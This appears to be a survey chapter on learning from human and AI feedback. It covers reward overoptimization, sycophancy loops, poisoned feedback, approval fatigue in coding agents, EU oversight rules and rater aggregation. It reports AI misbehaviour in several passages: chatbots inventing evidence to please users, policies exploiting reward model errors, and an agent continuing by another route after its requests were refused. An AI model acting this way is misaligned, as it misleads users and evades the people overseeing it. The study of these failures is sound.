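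They measured how far a policy had moved with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much its answers differ from those of the original policy. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gain in true score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

for best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one. For reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

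In both formulas, α reflects how fast the true score improves at first, and β reflects how strongly the reward model's errors lower it. Both values depend on the reward model and its training data.

In the first formula, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers and gives a gain of 1. Picking the best of 60,000 answers would give a gain of only 0.66, even though the reward model would score the winning answer higher.

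Random error alone would not cause this decline. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Half of any gain in the score is then noise, but the other half is real improvement, so true quality keeps rising. Gao and colleagues found that it fell, so the errors must have been more harmful than this kind of noise.

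Larger reward models and more data both helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Penalising the policy for moving away from its original version had the same effect on the true score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

Overoptimization also occurs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on people's preferences. With GPT-4 as the judge, the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the results for these methods, and a quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well.

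How far a company can safely push depends on how much feedback it has. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit for a simplified model in which the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread in quality, K is the KL divergence the company allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. The smaller of the two terms in the brackets sets the limit. If 2pM is 1,000 and the data term is the smaller one, doubling the possible gain would take about a billion times as many comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons would justify raising K by only about 2.3.

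In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied up to 300,000 labels to much smaller reward models. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of log M, a formula that explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gain. When the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels, the formula explained about 95% to 96%. With noisy labels and the smallest model, a formula proportional to log M fitted very slightly better, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact curve. The researchers have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or full training of a policy.

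A company with millions of users therefore gains little from collecting more feedback of the same kind. But the theory assumes that someone chose the comparisons in advance. A central learner can instead collect reactions to the newest policy, which may reveal faults that the old data could not, as in Christiano and colleagues' game of Pong. Frequent releases also risk carrying the model a long way, even if the company limits how far each version may move from the one before, because many small steps in the same direction can add up.

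### When the system shapes the beliefs behind the feedback

New feedback is less of a safeguard if the system has already changed what its users believe. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who is unsure of some fact, such as whether vaccines are safe. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to account for new evidence, but assumes the chatbot is impartial.

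In each of 100 rounds, she voices an opinion and the chatbot replies with a piece of evidence. An impartial chatbot picks one of two true findings at random. A sycophantic one gives whichever claim best supports what she just said, inventing it if necessary. If she voices doubt about the flu shot, the sycophantic chatbot might mention a real case of a severe allergic reaction, or a study that does not exist. She becomes a little more doubtful, so she is more likely to voice doubt in the next round.

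The user almost never became 99% sure of the falsehood with an impartial chatbot, but did so half the time with one that was sycophantic in every reply. Even sycophancy in one reply out of ten raised the rate significantly. Restricting the chatbot to true statements helped, but it could still mislead her by selecting which truths to mention. Warning her that it might be sycophantic also helped, but didn't fully protect her. A warned user was easiest to mislead when the chatbot was sycophantic only some of the time, because constant sycophancy was easier to detect.

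*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a form of circular reasoning in which a user states a belief, the chatbot chooses evidence to match it, and the user treats that evidence as independent. Each such user grows more certain, but on average they get no closer to the truth.

Neither model includes retraining. But a user who has talked herself into a false belief this way would sincerely give a thumbs-up to the replies that convinced her, and a central learner would then reinforce those replies. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this larger loop, in which an assistant learns from its users' beliefs while they learn from it.

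Suppose 100 people consult one assistant. It adopts each person's belief at a fifth of the confidence she has in it, which gives it 100 × 0.2 = 20 times one person's confidence. Each person then gives the assistant's answer a fifth of its stated weight, so four times her original confidence comes back to her as if it were new evidence. Part of it is her own opinion, and the rest comes from people making the same mistake. In the next round, 16 times her original confidence comes back.

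If N counts the users and the assistant together, λ₁ is the weight that the assistant gives each user, and λ₂ is the weight that each user gives the assistant, then the loop amplifies itself when

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

Qiu and colleagues prove that when the weights exceed a threshold, which is 0.1 for 100 users, the group never settles on the truth, even though everyone keeps making fresh, unbiased observations of their own. In their simulations, the group became certain of a false value. Below the threshold, the effect of repeated opinions fades and the observations determine what the group believes. With a million users, smaller weights would be enough to keep the group from the truth, but Qiu and colleagues expect people to give an opinion less weight as the group behind it grows. The result also assumes that nobody corrects for the double counting.

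Evidence from real use is mixed. Qiu and colleagues examined chat logs from about 167,000 people and measured how varied their messages were on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. It also turned downwards when new versions of the models went live, as the hypothesis predicts. The researchers do not know why these drops occurred and call their evidence preliminary.

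People's tastes can change along with their beliefs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) simulates an image generator that trains on the pictures its users choose, while their preferences drift towards what it produces. When users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When users initially preferred cats, the generator moved towards cats.

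The drift in preferences probably had little to do with this outcome. In the main experiments, preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the generator's output in each round, so after 20 rounds the original preference still made up about 82% of the current one. The simulated users had wanted aeroplanes from the start and chose them very consistently. The experiment mainly shows that repeated selection can make a generator produce almost nothing but what users already preferred.

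Fixed outside data prevented this. When ordinary photographs made up 90% of each training batch, all ten kinds of picture stayed almost equally common, whichever kind users preferred. A company might need less outside data if it chooses that data carefully. In another test, outside data chosen to favour four at-risk kinds of picture kept each of them above 8% while filling only a third of the batch, whereas an even mix failed to do so even when it filled half. Wei and colleagues also prove that enough outside data always leads to a single stable result, but the guarantee is very conservative. With the settings of the main experiments, it would apply only if fewer than one training example in ten billion came from users' choices.

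### Feedback given in bad faith

Some people deliberately give the system false feedback, as a few users in Liu and colleagues' chat logs did when they used praise to further a jailbreak. A coordinated group could have a larger effect, because its false votes would all push the system in the same direction.

The more closely the honest raters are divided, the smaller a group of liars needs to be to sway the result. If 60% of the honest raters prefer the better of two answers, liars must make up a sixth of all raters to force a tie. If the honest raters split 51 to 49, 2% is enough. On a rare topic that only 20 honest users have rated, a few dozen accounts could outvote them all.

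Low response rates give hostile accounts more influence. If ordinary users react to one message in a thousand, as with hearts at Meta, 100 hostile accounts that reacted to every message would produce as many reactions as 100,000 equally active ordinary users. This is a calculation, not a measurement of real attacks, and a trained model may respond more or less strongly than the vote count suggests. Wei and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Wei and Zhang that malicious choices can systematically misalign a model that trains on what its users select, and that adding real data makes the model more robust.

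A company can limit how much influence each account has. In the example above, this would reduce the 100 hostile accounts to the influence of 100 ordinary users, but it would not stop someone who can open thousands of accounts. Mixing in trusted data also dilutes an attack. If trusted data make up 90% of every batch, hostile feedback can make up at most 10%, but honest users' feedback is diluted just as much.

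It is hard to filter out suspicious raters reliably. A check for inconsistency would catch people who click at random, but not a coordinated group that gives the same false answer every time. A company could instead discard votes that differ sharply from the majority's, but this would also discard honest votes from minorities, such as the low-income students in Siththaranjan and colleagues' example.

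## Who steers, and whether oversight works

When a company discards votes that look suspicious, it decides whose feedback counts, and the people who cast the votes have no say. They have little say in most of the other decisions that shape a shared model. Someone can change its course at five points:

| Point of control | Who holds it | How fast it acts | What that person must notice |
|---|---|---|---|
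| Giving a signal | A user or paid rater | With a later version, which takes hours at Cursor and about a month on Meta's character team | Whether the result in front of her is good |
| Taking over, or refusing an action | A user or remote operator | At once, but only in that task | That the system is about to go wrong |
| Choosing what counts as reward | The company's staff | From the next round of training | That high scores no longer mean good work |
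| Approving or refusing a new version | The company's staff | Before release | A fault that the tests may not measure |
| Rolling back | The company's staff | In about a day for GPT-4o | That a version already in use is doing harm |

One user's signal is weak because the central learner pools it with signals from many others. Cursor's Tab handles more than 400 million requests each day, so a programmer who triggers 1,000 of them supplies at most one reaction in 400,000.

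Setting the reward is far more powerful. If an engineer doubled the 0.25 penalty for a rejected suggestion in the simplified version of Tab's reward, showing a suggestion with a chance p of acceptance would earn on average

0.75p − 0.5(1 − p) = 1.25p − 0.5

This is positive only when p is above 40%, up from 25%. Suggestions with a 30% chance of acceptance would gradually disappear for everyone, even though no user had changed her behaviour.

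Users can leave or complain in public, and enough of them may force a change, but the company's staff still choose what to change.

### Whose aims the loop serves

An expert with a stop button can keep a system to its goal, but someone has to choose the goal first. Rahwan (2017) argues in *Society-in-the-Loop* that putting an expert in the loop does not settle that choice. In his account, the human in the loop has two jobs. One is to catch mistakes, such as a credit-scoring program turning down an adult because of a typing error in his age. The other is to be held responsible if the system does harm.

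That is enough when everyone wants the same thing. An airline and its passengers all want the plane to land safely, so a pilot who watches the autopilot serves them all. But software that controls millions of self-driving cars can make passengers safer by putting pedestrians at greater risk. An engineer may understand the software perfectly and still have no special authority to decide how much risk pedestrians should bear. Rahwan compares this to setting a speed limit. A limit of zero would end accidents, but it would also end driving, so regulators look for a balance that society will accept.

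His proposal, "society in the loop", adds a social contract to the human in the loop. The groups affected by a system would agree on the values it should pursue and who should bear the burdens, then monitor whether it complied. Many of those groups are missing from the feedback loops described so far. For example, people who use a program written with Composer never rate Composer's edits, and a lonely user's family cannot rate the character that keeps him up at night.

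Rahwan admits that the tools for this are lacking. Lawyers and ethicists can often identify a wrong without being able to state it in a form engineers can build into a system. Engineers cannot always describe a system's behaviour in terms outsiders can check. Rahwan and his colleagues collected more than 30 million decisions from the public about dilemmas for self-driving cars, but someone still has to choose how to combine such answers, and the Pell Grant example showed how much depends on that choice. The public also can't deliberate over a new version every five hours, but it could set standing limits, such as a ban on rewarding a chatbot for keeping children online, and appoint someone to check that companies respect them.

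Companies have a reasonable case for holding the strongest controls themselves. Across many sessions, their staff can see patterns that no user can, such as Composer's excess of clarifying questions. A central team can also fix a fault for everyone at once and refuse to learn from users who praise a model for harmful help. If users voted on the reward instead, an organised group could control the result.

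These are good reasons for one party to operate the controls, but weaker reasons for that party to choose the aims without outside checks, because a company may earn money from what it rewards the AI system for, such as long conversations.

### Whether supervisors notice errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system without checking its work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. It also cites research showing that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with something else, and being busy is often why they wanted an assistant.

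Coding agents make this kind of inattention easier to study because many of them ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests.

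That figure doesn't prove users are careless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of commands. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they seem to read some of what it shows them.

A planted error is a better test of oversight. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

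Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action instead of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused six commands that it allowed, so also requiring their approval would have raised the total only slightly, to 943, or 89.6%.

Anthropic published these figures to defend a change to its own product. The testers had less at stake than programmers working on their own files, and they knew they were in a test environment, so they may have assumed that nothing could go wrong. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often professionals catch dangerous commands in their own projects. The decline during a session is consistent with approval fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 requests may have differed from those who saw fewer.

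Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety software had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, a model graded the harm, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work.

Developers describe similar habits. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 people who use coding agents, 61% of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code often approved at least one type of action without close review. An agent can delete data or read a password without leaving any trace in the code, so reviewing the code can miss these actions. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents were more likely than others to approve actions without close review, perhaps because heavy users both hear about more incidents and face more approval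 requests.

The survey relied on developers' self-reports, and its sample was not representative. The researchers excluded 380 of 583 submissions, many of them because they were completed too quickly. One excluded submission included an answer beginning "A strong survey response would be:", so the respondent had probably asked a chatbot to fill in the survey.

Even an attentive user cannot judge a request that doesn't show what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the same cases, the request did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.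 Showing the whole script would give the user more to read, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that more transparency does not always make oversight easier.

Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* turned down several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and they could not tell whether it was still within the boundary they had tried to set. Finding another way is useful when a user objects to one command, but not when they object to the agent's goal.

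Experienced users seem to give AI agents more freedom but interrupt them more often. In an Anthropic study reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users interrupted in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They may have switched from checking every step to watching for trouble, like the driver in HG-DAgger. The figures don't measure whether they interrupted at the right moments.

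*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that commercial agents often leave users to choose between answering many permission requests and accepting an automated reviewer they have little or no control over. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Users can switch it off or add rules that block particular actions, and a team's administrator can choose a different default for everyone. But while auto mode is on, it ignores any user rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code. Anthropic has taken over a decision that users used to make, and its own evidence suggests that it decides better than most of them did.

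Habitual approval would do further harm if a company trained a model on it. Anthropic's experiment did not involve training, but a central learner that treated approval as positive feedback would have learned from 910 dangerous commands as if they were good examples.

### How giving feedback affects trust

People tend to like some control over an AI system, and earlier research found that even slight control makes them more willing to use an imperfect one. Correcting a system's mistakes can have the opposite effect. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, asked 153 people to review 90 photographs in which software had supposedly marked every human face. Some participants corrected the marks and believed the system learned from them between rounds. The others only said whether each photograph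 was marked correctly, and did not expect the system to learn.

In fact, the researchers had prepared every result in advance. For some people the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over three rounds, for some it stayed at 80%, and for the rest it fell from 90% to 70%. Whichever version they saw, people who made corrections trusted the system less than people who did not, and thought it was less accurate. The researchers had expected people who made corrections to trust the system more if it improved. They suspect that fixing an error makes it easier to remember.

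The two groups differed both in what they did and in whether they thought the system was learning. To separate these effects, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) added a group that made corrections without expecting the system to learn, and another that only judged the photographs but expected it to learn. Accuracy stayed at 80% throughout. Being told that the system was learning had no significant effect on any measure.

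Making corrections also had a weaker effect than stated in the paper's abstract. According to the abstract, giving feedback on these photographs lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but neither difference was statistically significant among the 107 people in the new analysis. The only significant difference was that people who made corrections took a more negative view of how the system had changed over time. Two of the four groups reused data from 2020, so this was not an independent replication of the first experiment.

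The other two experiments in the 2026 paper involved a more subjective task. Software classified textbook passages as history or computer science and listed the five words that had most influenced each decision. One group of participants gave no feedback, a second corrected the topic and rated the list, and a third also rewrote the list to show which words they thought most relevant. Feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy in either experiment, one with 144 online workers and the other with 94 people from a university computing department.

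Participants in every group thought the text system had improved, although its accuracy stayed at 80%. They had thought the photograph system was getting worse, though its accuracy was also constant. Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference to subjectivity, since a missed face is clearly an error but the best five words are a matter of opinion. They acknowledge that they did not test this directly. The text system also gave reasons for its decisions, which may have made it seem more sensible over time.

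People also readily believed that they were steering. In the new photograph experiment, participants who had been told that the system was learning gave an average rating of 4.71 out of 7 to the statement that it used their feedback correctly, although it had used none of their feedback. A feedback button can therefore make users feel they have influence whether or not they do, and they can't easily check from their own sessions.

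### When a task takes hours

A coding assistant that makes an edit every few minutes may get dozens of reactions in an afternoon, while one that works alone for four hours gets only one. That one reaction may be clearer, as Jackson and colleagues expect. In Liang and colleagues' study, shoppers judged their advisers more accurately once they knew how their purchases had turned out.

Credit assignment, the problem of tracing a result back to one step, gets harder as tasks get longer. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* explains that one attempt can now span hundreds of thousands of tokens, which may hide the effect of a single bad tool call.

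Pooling results from many users can help a company detect an agent's bad habits. Suppose a habit lowers the agent's success rate on long tasks from 70% to 60%. By the usual statistical standards, the company would need about 350 results with the habit and 350 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A popular service could collect those quickly if the habit were common, but it would need about 3.5 million tasks if the habit appeared in only one task in 10,000. The company would also have to check whether the agent used the habit mainly on hard tasks, because that would make the habit look more harmful than it was.

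*Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning Can Suffice for Long-Horizon Interactive Agents* (2026) argues that judging only the outcome can be enough to train agents on long tasks. It attributes earlier disappointing results to how developers trained their agents, for example by cutting tasks short, leaving out hard ones, reusing stale data and allowing too few attempts at each task. The number of attempts matters because the training method it discusses scores each attempt against others at the same task. If an agent succeeds 5% of the time, all four attempts in a group of four will fail 81% of the time, leaving nothing to compare. With 64 attempts, that happens less than 4% of the time.

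The argument is stronger for simulated training than for learning from live users. A simulator can run one task 64 times, but a live user usually needs a task, such as filing a refund claim, done only once, so there is rarely a second attempt to compare with the first.

Better displays might also help people judge long pieces of work. Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, argues that researchers too often treat the rater's screen as a minor detail. One interface he describes breaks two answers into claims and links the ones that correspond, so the rater can see where the answers differ. He suggests that future interfaces could show an agent's intermediate steps or have another model summarise long outputs. A user who saw those steps could say which one went wrong.

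Even a clear judgement of the outcome comes too late to prevent harm during that task. If the agent sent a confidential file to the wrong client in the first hour, a user who reviews the outcome in the fourth hour can only report the mistake. Feedback on the whole outcome can improve the next version, but it can't replace the ability to intervene while the agent is working.

### What the EU AI Act requires

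The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Ordinary coding assistants and chatbots usually fall outside this class. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

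Ben Green criticises this general approach in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveys 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. Worse, the policies can legitimise a faulty system, because an agency can point to the human reviewer instead of showing that the system is fit for use. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green wants it to justify using one at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

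A weak check can still be better than none. A reviewer who catches one error in seven prevents some harm, provided that the agency does not adopt a worse system because she is there. Rahwan's point about responsibility is another reason to keep a reviewer, since victims need someone to hold to account. But if she had no realistic chance of catching the error, blaming her protects the people who built or bought the system, which is part of Green's complaint.

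Article 14 requires more than a person's presence, since she must be able to understand and stop the system. But being aware of automation bias does not guarantee that she will resist it, and the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who knew about incidents were no more careful as a result. Planted errors, like the one in Anthropic's experiment, would give an agency some of the evidence that Green asks for. They would also fit Natarajan and colleagues' advice to measure how well the person and the AI perform together, as well as how accurate the AI is alone, when a human makes the decision.

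Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. Suppose a hiring tool ranks applicants, recruiters usually accept its ranking, and the tool learns from their decisions. If the recruiters accept out of habit, their decisions will reflect the tool's bias rather than their own judgement, and the tool will learn from that bias again. The oversight that Article 14 requires would then create the kind of feedback loop that Article 15 is meant to control.

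Neither duty applies yet. Most high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

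## Ways to depend less on reliable feedback

Until the duties the EU imposes apply, a company that doubts its feedback has to choose its own safeguards. One of the oldest is to give more weight to raters who are usually right.

### Weighting raters by their accuracy

Suppose three raters check whether answers contain a factual error. One is right 90% of the time and the other two 60% of the time. If "yes" and "no" are equally common and the raters make their mistakes independently, the best rule is a weighted vote. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, give the weight for a rater who is right with probability p:

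w = ln(p / (1 − p))

The three weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the weighted vote always follows the first rater. It would take six of the weaker raters to outvote her. If she says yes and the other two say no, the chance that she is right is 80%, because 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 is four times 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6. Because it follows her, the weighted vote is right 90% of the time, compared with 79% for a simple majority.

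A company can estimate its raters' accuracy by mixing in questions with known answers, which *Trustworthy Human Computation* (Kashima, Oyama and colleagues, 2022) describes as a common check. But the estimate can be misleading when there are only a few such questions. A rater who gets five out of five right has an estimated accuracy (p) of 100%, which gives her an infinite weight. For small samples, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a milder weight, p − 0.5, which would give her 0.5.

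Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate accuracy without any known answers. They had medical records in mind, where several doctors may describe the same patient differently. The procedure works like this:

1. For each question, assume that the majority's answer is right.
2. Compare each rater's answers with these, and calculate how often she says yes when the answer is yes and how often she says yes when it is no.
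3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each answer to each question.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule:

P(k is right | votes) ∝ π_k × θ_1(v_1 | k) × θ_2(v_2 | k) × …

Here π_k is how often k is the right answer, and θ_1(v_1 | k) is how often rater 1 votes v_1 when k is right.

Dawid and Skene called the algorithm "slow but sure". With the three raters above and plenty of questions, the first pass estimates their accuracy at 82%, 76% and 76%, because it compares them with the majority, which is often wrong. After six passes, the first rater's vote outweighs the other two combined. Further passes move the estimates towards 90%, 60% and 60%.

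Separate rates for each answer also help with one-sided raters. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) point out in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that someone who says yes 90% of the time, whatever the truth, ends up with no influence. They applied the procedure to crowd workers' judgements of what words meant in particular sentences, with up to 25 workers per sentence. It assigned high certainty to most labels, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, and the crowd's labels cost less than half as much as the trained annotators' labels. But the procedure estimates this certainty itself, so the estimate is reliable only if the procedure's assumptions are.

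*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states two of these assumptions: raters behave consistently, and their errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. If the two weaker raters share a misconception and always give the same answer, they form the majority on every question. The procedure then estimates their accuracy at 100% and the best rater's at 58%, and more passes don't change these estimates. The final labels are right 60% of the time, while the best rater alone would have been right 90%.

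Kashima and colleagues list extensions that model correlations between raters. These can show that two people agree suspiciously often, but people also agree when they both know the answer. To tell the difference, a company needs some answers from another source.

The procedure also assumes that each question has one right answer. In the Pell Grant example, it would treat the high-income majority's choice as correct and conclude that low-income students were nearly always wrong. It gives a negative weight to anyone whose estimated accuracy is below 50%, so the low-income students' votes for mentioning the grant would count as evidence against mentioning it.

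### Learning a spread of preferences

Distributional preference learning, the method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, keeps such disagreement in the reward model. In one version, the model gives each answer an average value μ and a spread σ, and predicts that people prefer A to B with probability

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the normal distribution. If an answer wins only slightly more than half its comparisons even against much worse answers, a large spread explains the results better than a low average.

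The company can then score answers cautiously, for example by their 10th percentile instead of their average. Suppose answer A has an average of 1 and a spread of 0.5, while B has an average of 1.5 and a spread of 3. B has the higher average, but A's 10th percentile is 0.36 and B's is −2.34. This kind of scoring roughly halved how often a reward model preferred harmful answers when the prompt was a jailbreak.

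Caution hurts people with minority preferences. For example, it would remove the information about the Pell Grant, which most students do not want but some do. A wide spread may be more useful as a signal that the assistant should first ask a question, such as whether the student needs financial aid.

The method relies less on the assumption that a company can correctly interpret pooled choices as a single score. It still cannot distinguish differences in taste from guessing, or reveal a bias that everyone shares.

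### Asking for more than a verdict

Expert comments can explain which qualities earned a good or bad score. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, used such comments to update a grader, a language model that scores answers during training. In their most successful method, the policy (the model being trained) trains against the grader for a few hundred steps. An expert then assesses a fresh set of answers in writing, the grader trains to reproduce those assessments, and the policy's training resumes.

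They tested this on short stories by Qwen3-8B and on plans for AI safety experiments by Claude Haiku 4.5. The "expert" was a stronger Claude model, not a person. To set an upper limit, they trained each policy directly on the expert's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 assessments and raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. The table shows how much of that gain other methods achieved, and with how many fewer assessments.

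| What scored the answers | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Small grader without expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Small grader with a rubric based on the comments | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Small grader retrained on the comments | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

When a grader for stories learned only from the expert's numerical scores, the policy began to over-optimise within 200 steps in every round. A grader that learned from the expert's comments alone did as well as one that learned from both.

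Written comments therefore make a judgement easier to interpret correctly, but do not improve it. If the expert overrates long stories, the grader will learn to overrate them too, and from fewer examples. The smallest retraining run for stories still began with 3,000 assessments, which would take a person 1,000 hours at 20 minutes each. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice. Human specialists may disagree with each other more than one model's repeated assessments do.

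Users can also show what they wanted by fixing the work themselves. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model on the code that programmers at Tencent Cloud ended up with. When the model suggests code for a gap in a file, the software records the text on either side. It waits until the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding text, then saves whatever code is now in the gap. A larger language model trims this to the length of a useful suggestion, and filters remove faulty code and exposed passwords. The completion model is then trained to produce the resulting code directly.

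When a programmer rejects a suggestion, Cursor's Tab learns from the rejection, whereas *Echo* also records what the programmer wrote instead. Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent's programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among users outside the company, it was 25.01% with the earlier model and 37.55% with the new one. The share of code that came from the model rose less, from 35.2% to 38.3% inside the company, so programmers may have saved less typing than the rise in accepted suggestions implies. These are Tencent's own figures, and changes in users or projects over the five months could have affected the internal ones.

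The method assumes that people who are responsible for the result will make it correct. Dong and colleagues warn that the final code may instead be a temporary compromise, such as a quick hack. It is worse if a programmer accepts a suggestion without reading it, because her final code is then the model's own output, and training treats any bug in it as approved by her.

### Replacing or helping the judge

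For some tasks, software can check the outcome without relying on anyone's opinion, for example by running a program's tests or looking up whether a booking exists. In *Learning through Discernment*, a model that learned from true outcomes kept its gains for a simulated year and ended with a score of 61, compared with 5 for the models that judged their own work. Only one model learned from true outcomes for that long, but its score stayed between 55 and 64 from the second week on.

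Training on a check improves what the check measures, but may not improve other parts of the task. In Kongsilp's shop, an attempt counted as a success if the purchase earned at least half the available points. After two weeks of learning from true outcomes, models bought something in 99% of test tasks, up from 19%. But the purchases matched the requests no better, scoring an average of 63 out of 100 compared with 67 before training. The robot fleets that learn from success labels face the same limit, since a box can pass inspection with its contents badly arranged.

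No test can check the answer to some tasks, such as writing a condolence letter. For these, a company can write down principles and have a language model choose the answer that follows them better. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) describes this method. People still judged which answers were helpful, but a model judged which were less harmful, and its choices helped train the reward model. A model doesn't choose an answer just to close a pop-up, as a user might, and outsiders can read the principles if the company publishes them. But the company has to assume that the model has enough knowledge to judge and interprets the principles as the company intended.

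The main objection, which recent results support, is that this only moves trust from the raters to the judging model. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers with trusted labels. On one data set, each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. On a safety data set, they were right 71% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

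To show how much information a panel of n judges provides, Hossain and colleagues use a formula for the effective number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. For the three models on the first data set, ρ was 0.56, so n_eff was 1.41. Adding more judges helps less and less, because n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found the same problem in a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than its best member, which was right 71.8% of the time. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong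 9% of the time.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends combining models' votes with Dawid and Skene's procedure when the models have different biases. In Kohli's tests, however, neither that procedure nor weighting votes by accuracy closed more than 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct answers. Mixing strong and weak models made errors more independent in Hossain and colleagues' tests, but the effect on accuracy varied. On the first data set, a mixed panel of 11 was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges but was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On the safety data, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0% for those three.

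A judging model's reliability is at least easier to check than that of a million users, because a company can keep the judge fixed and test it on the same trusted questions before each release. But if the judge misses the same kind of error as the model it scores, the company will find out only if someone thought to include that kind of error in the questions.

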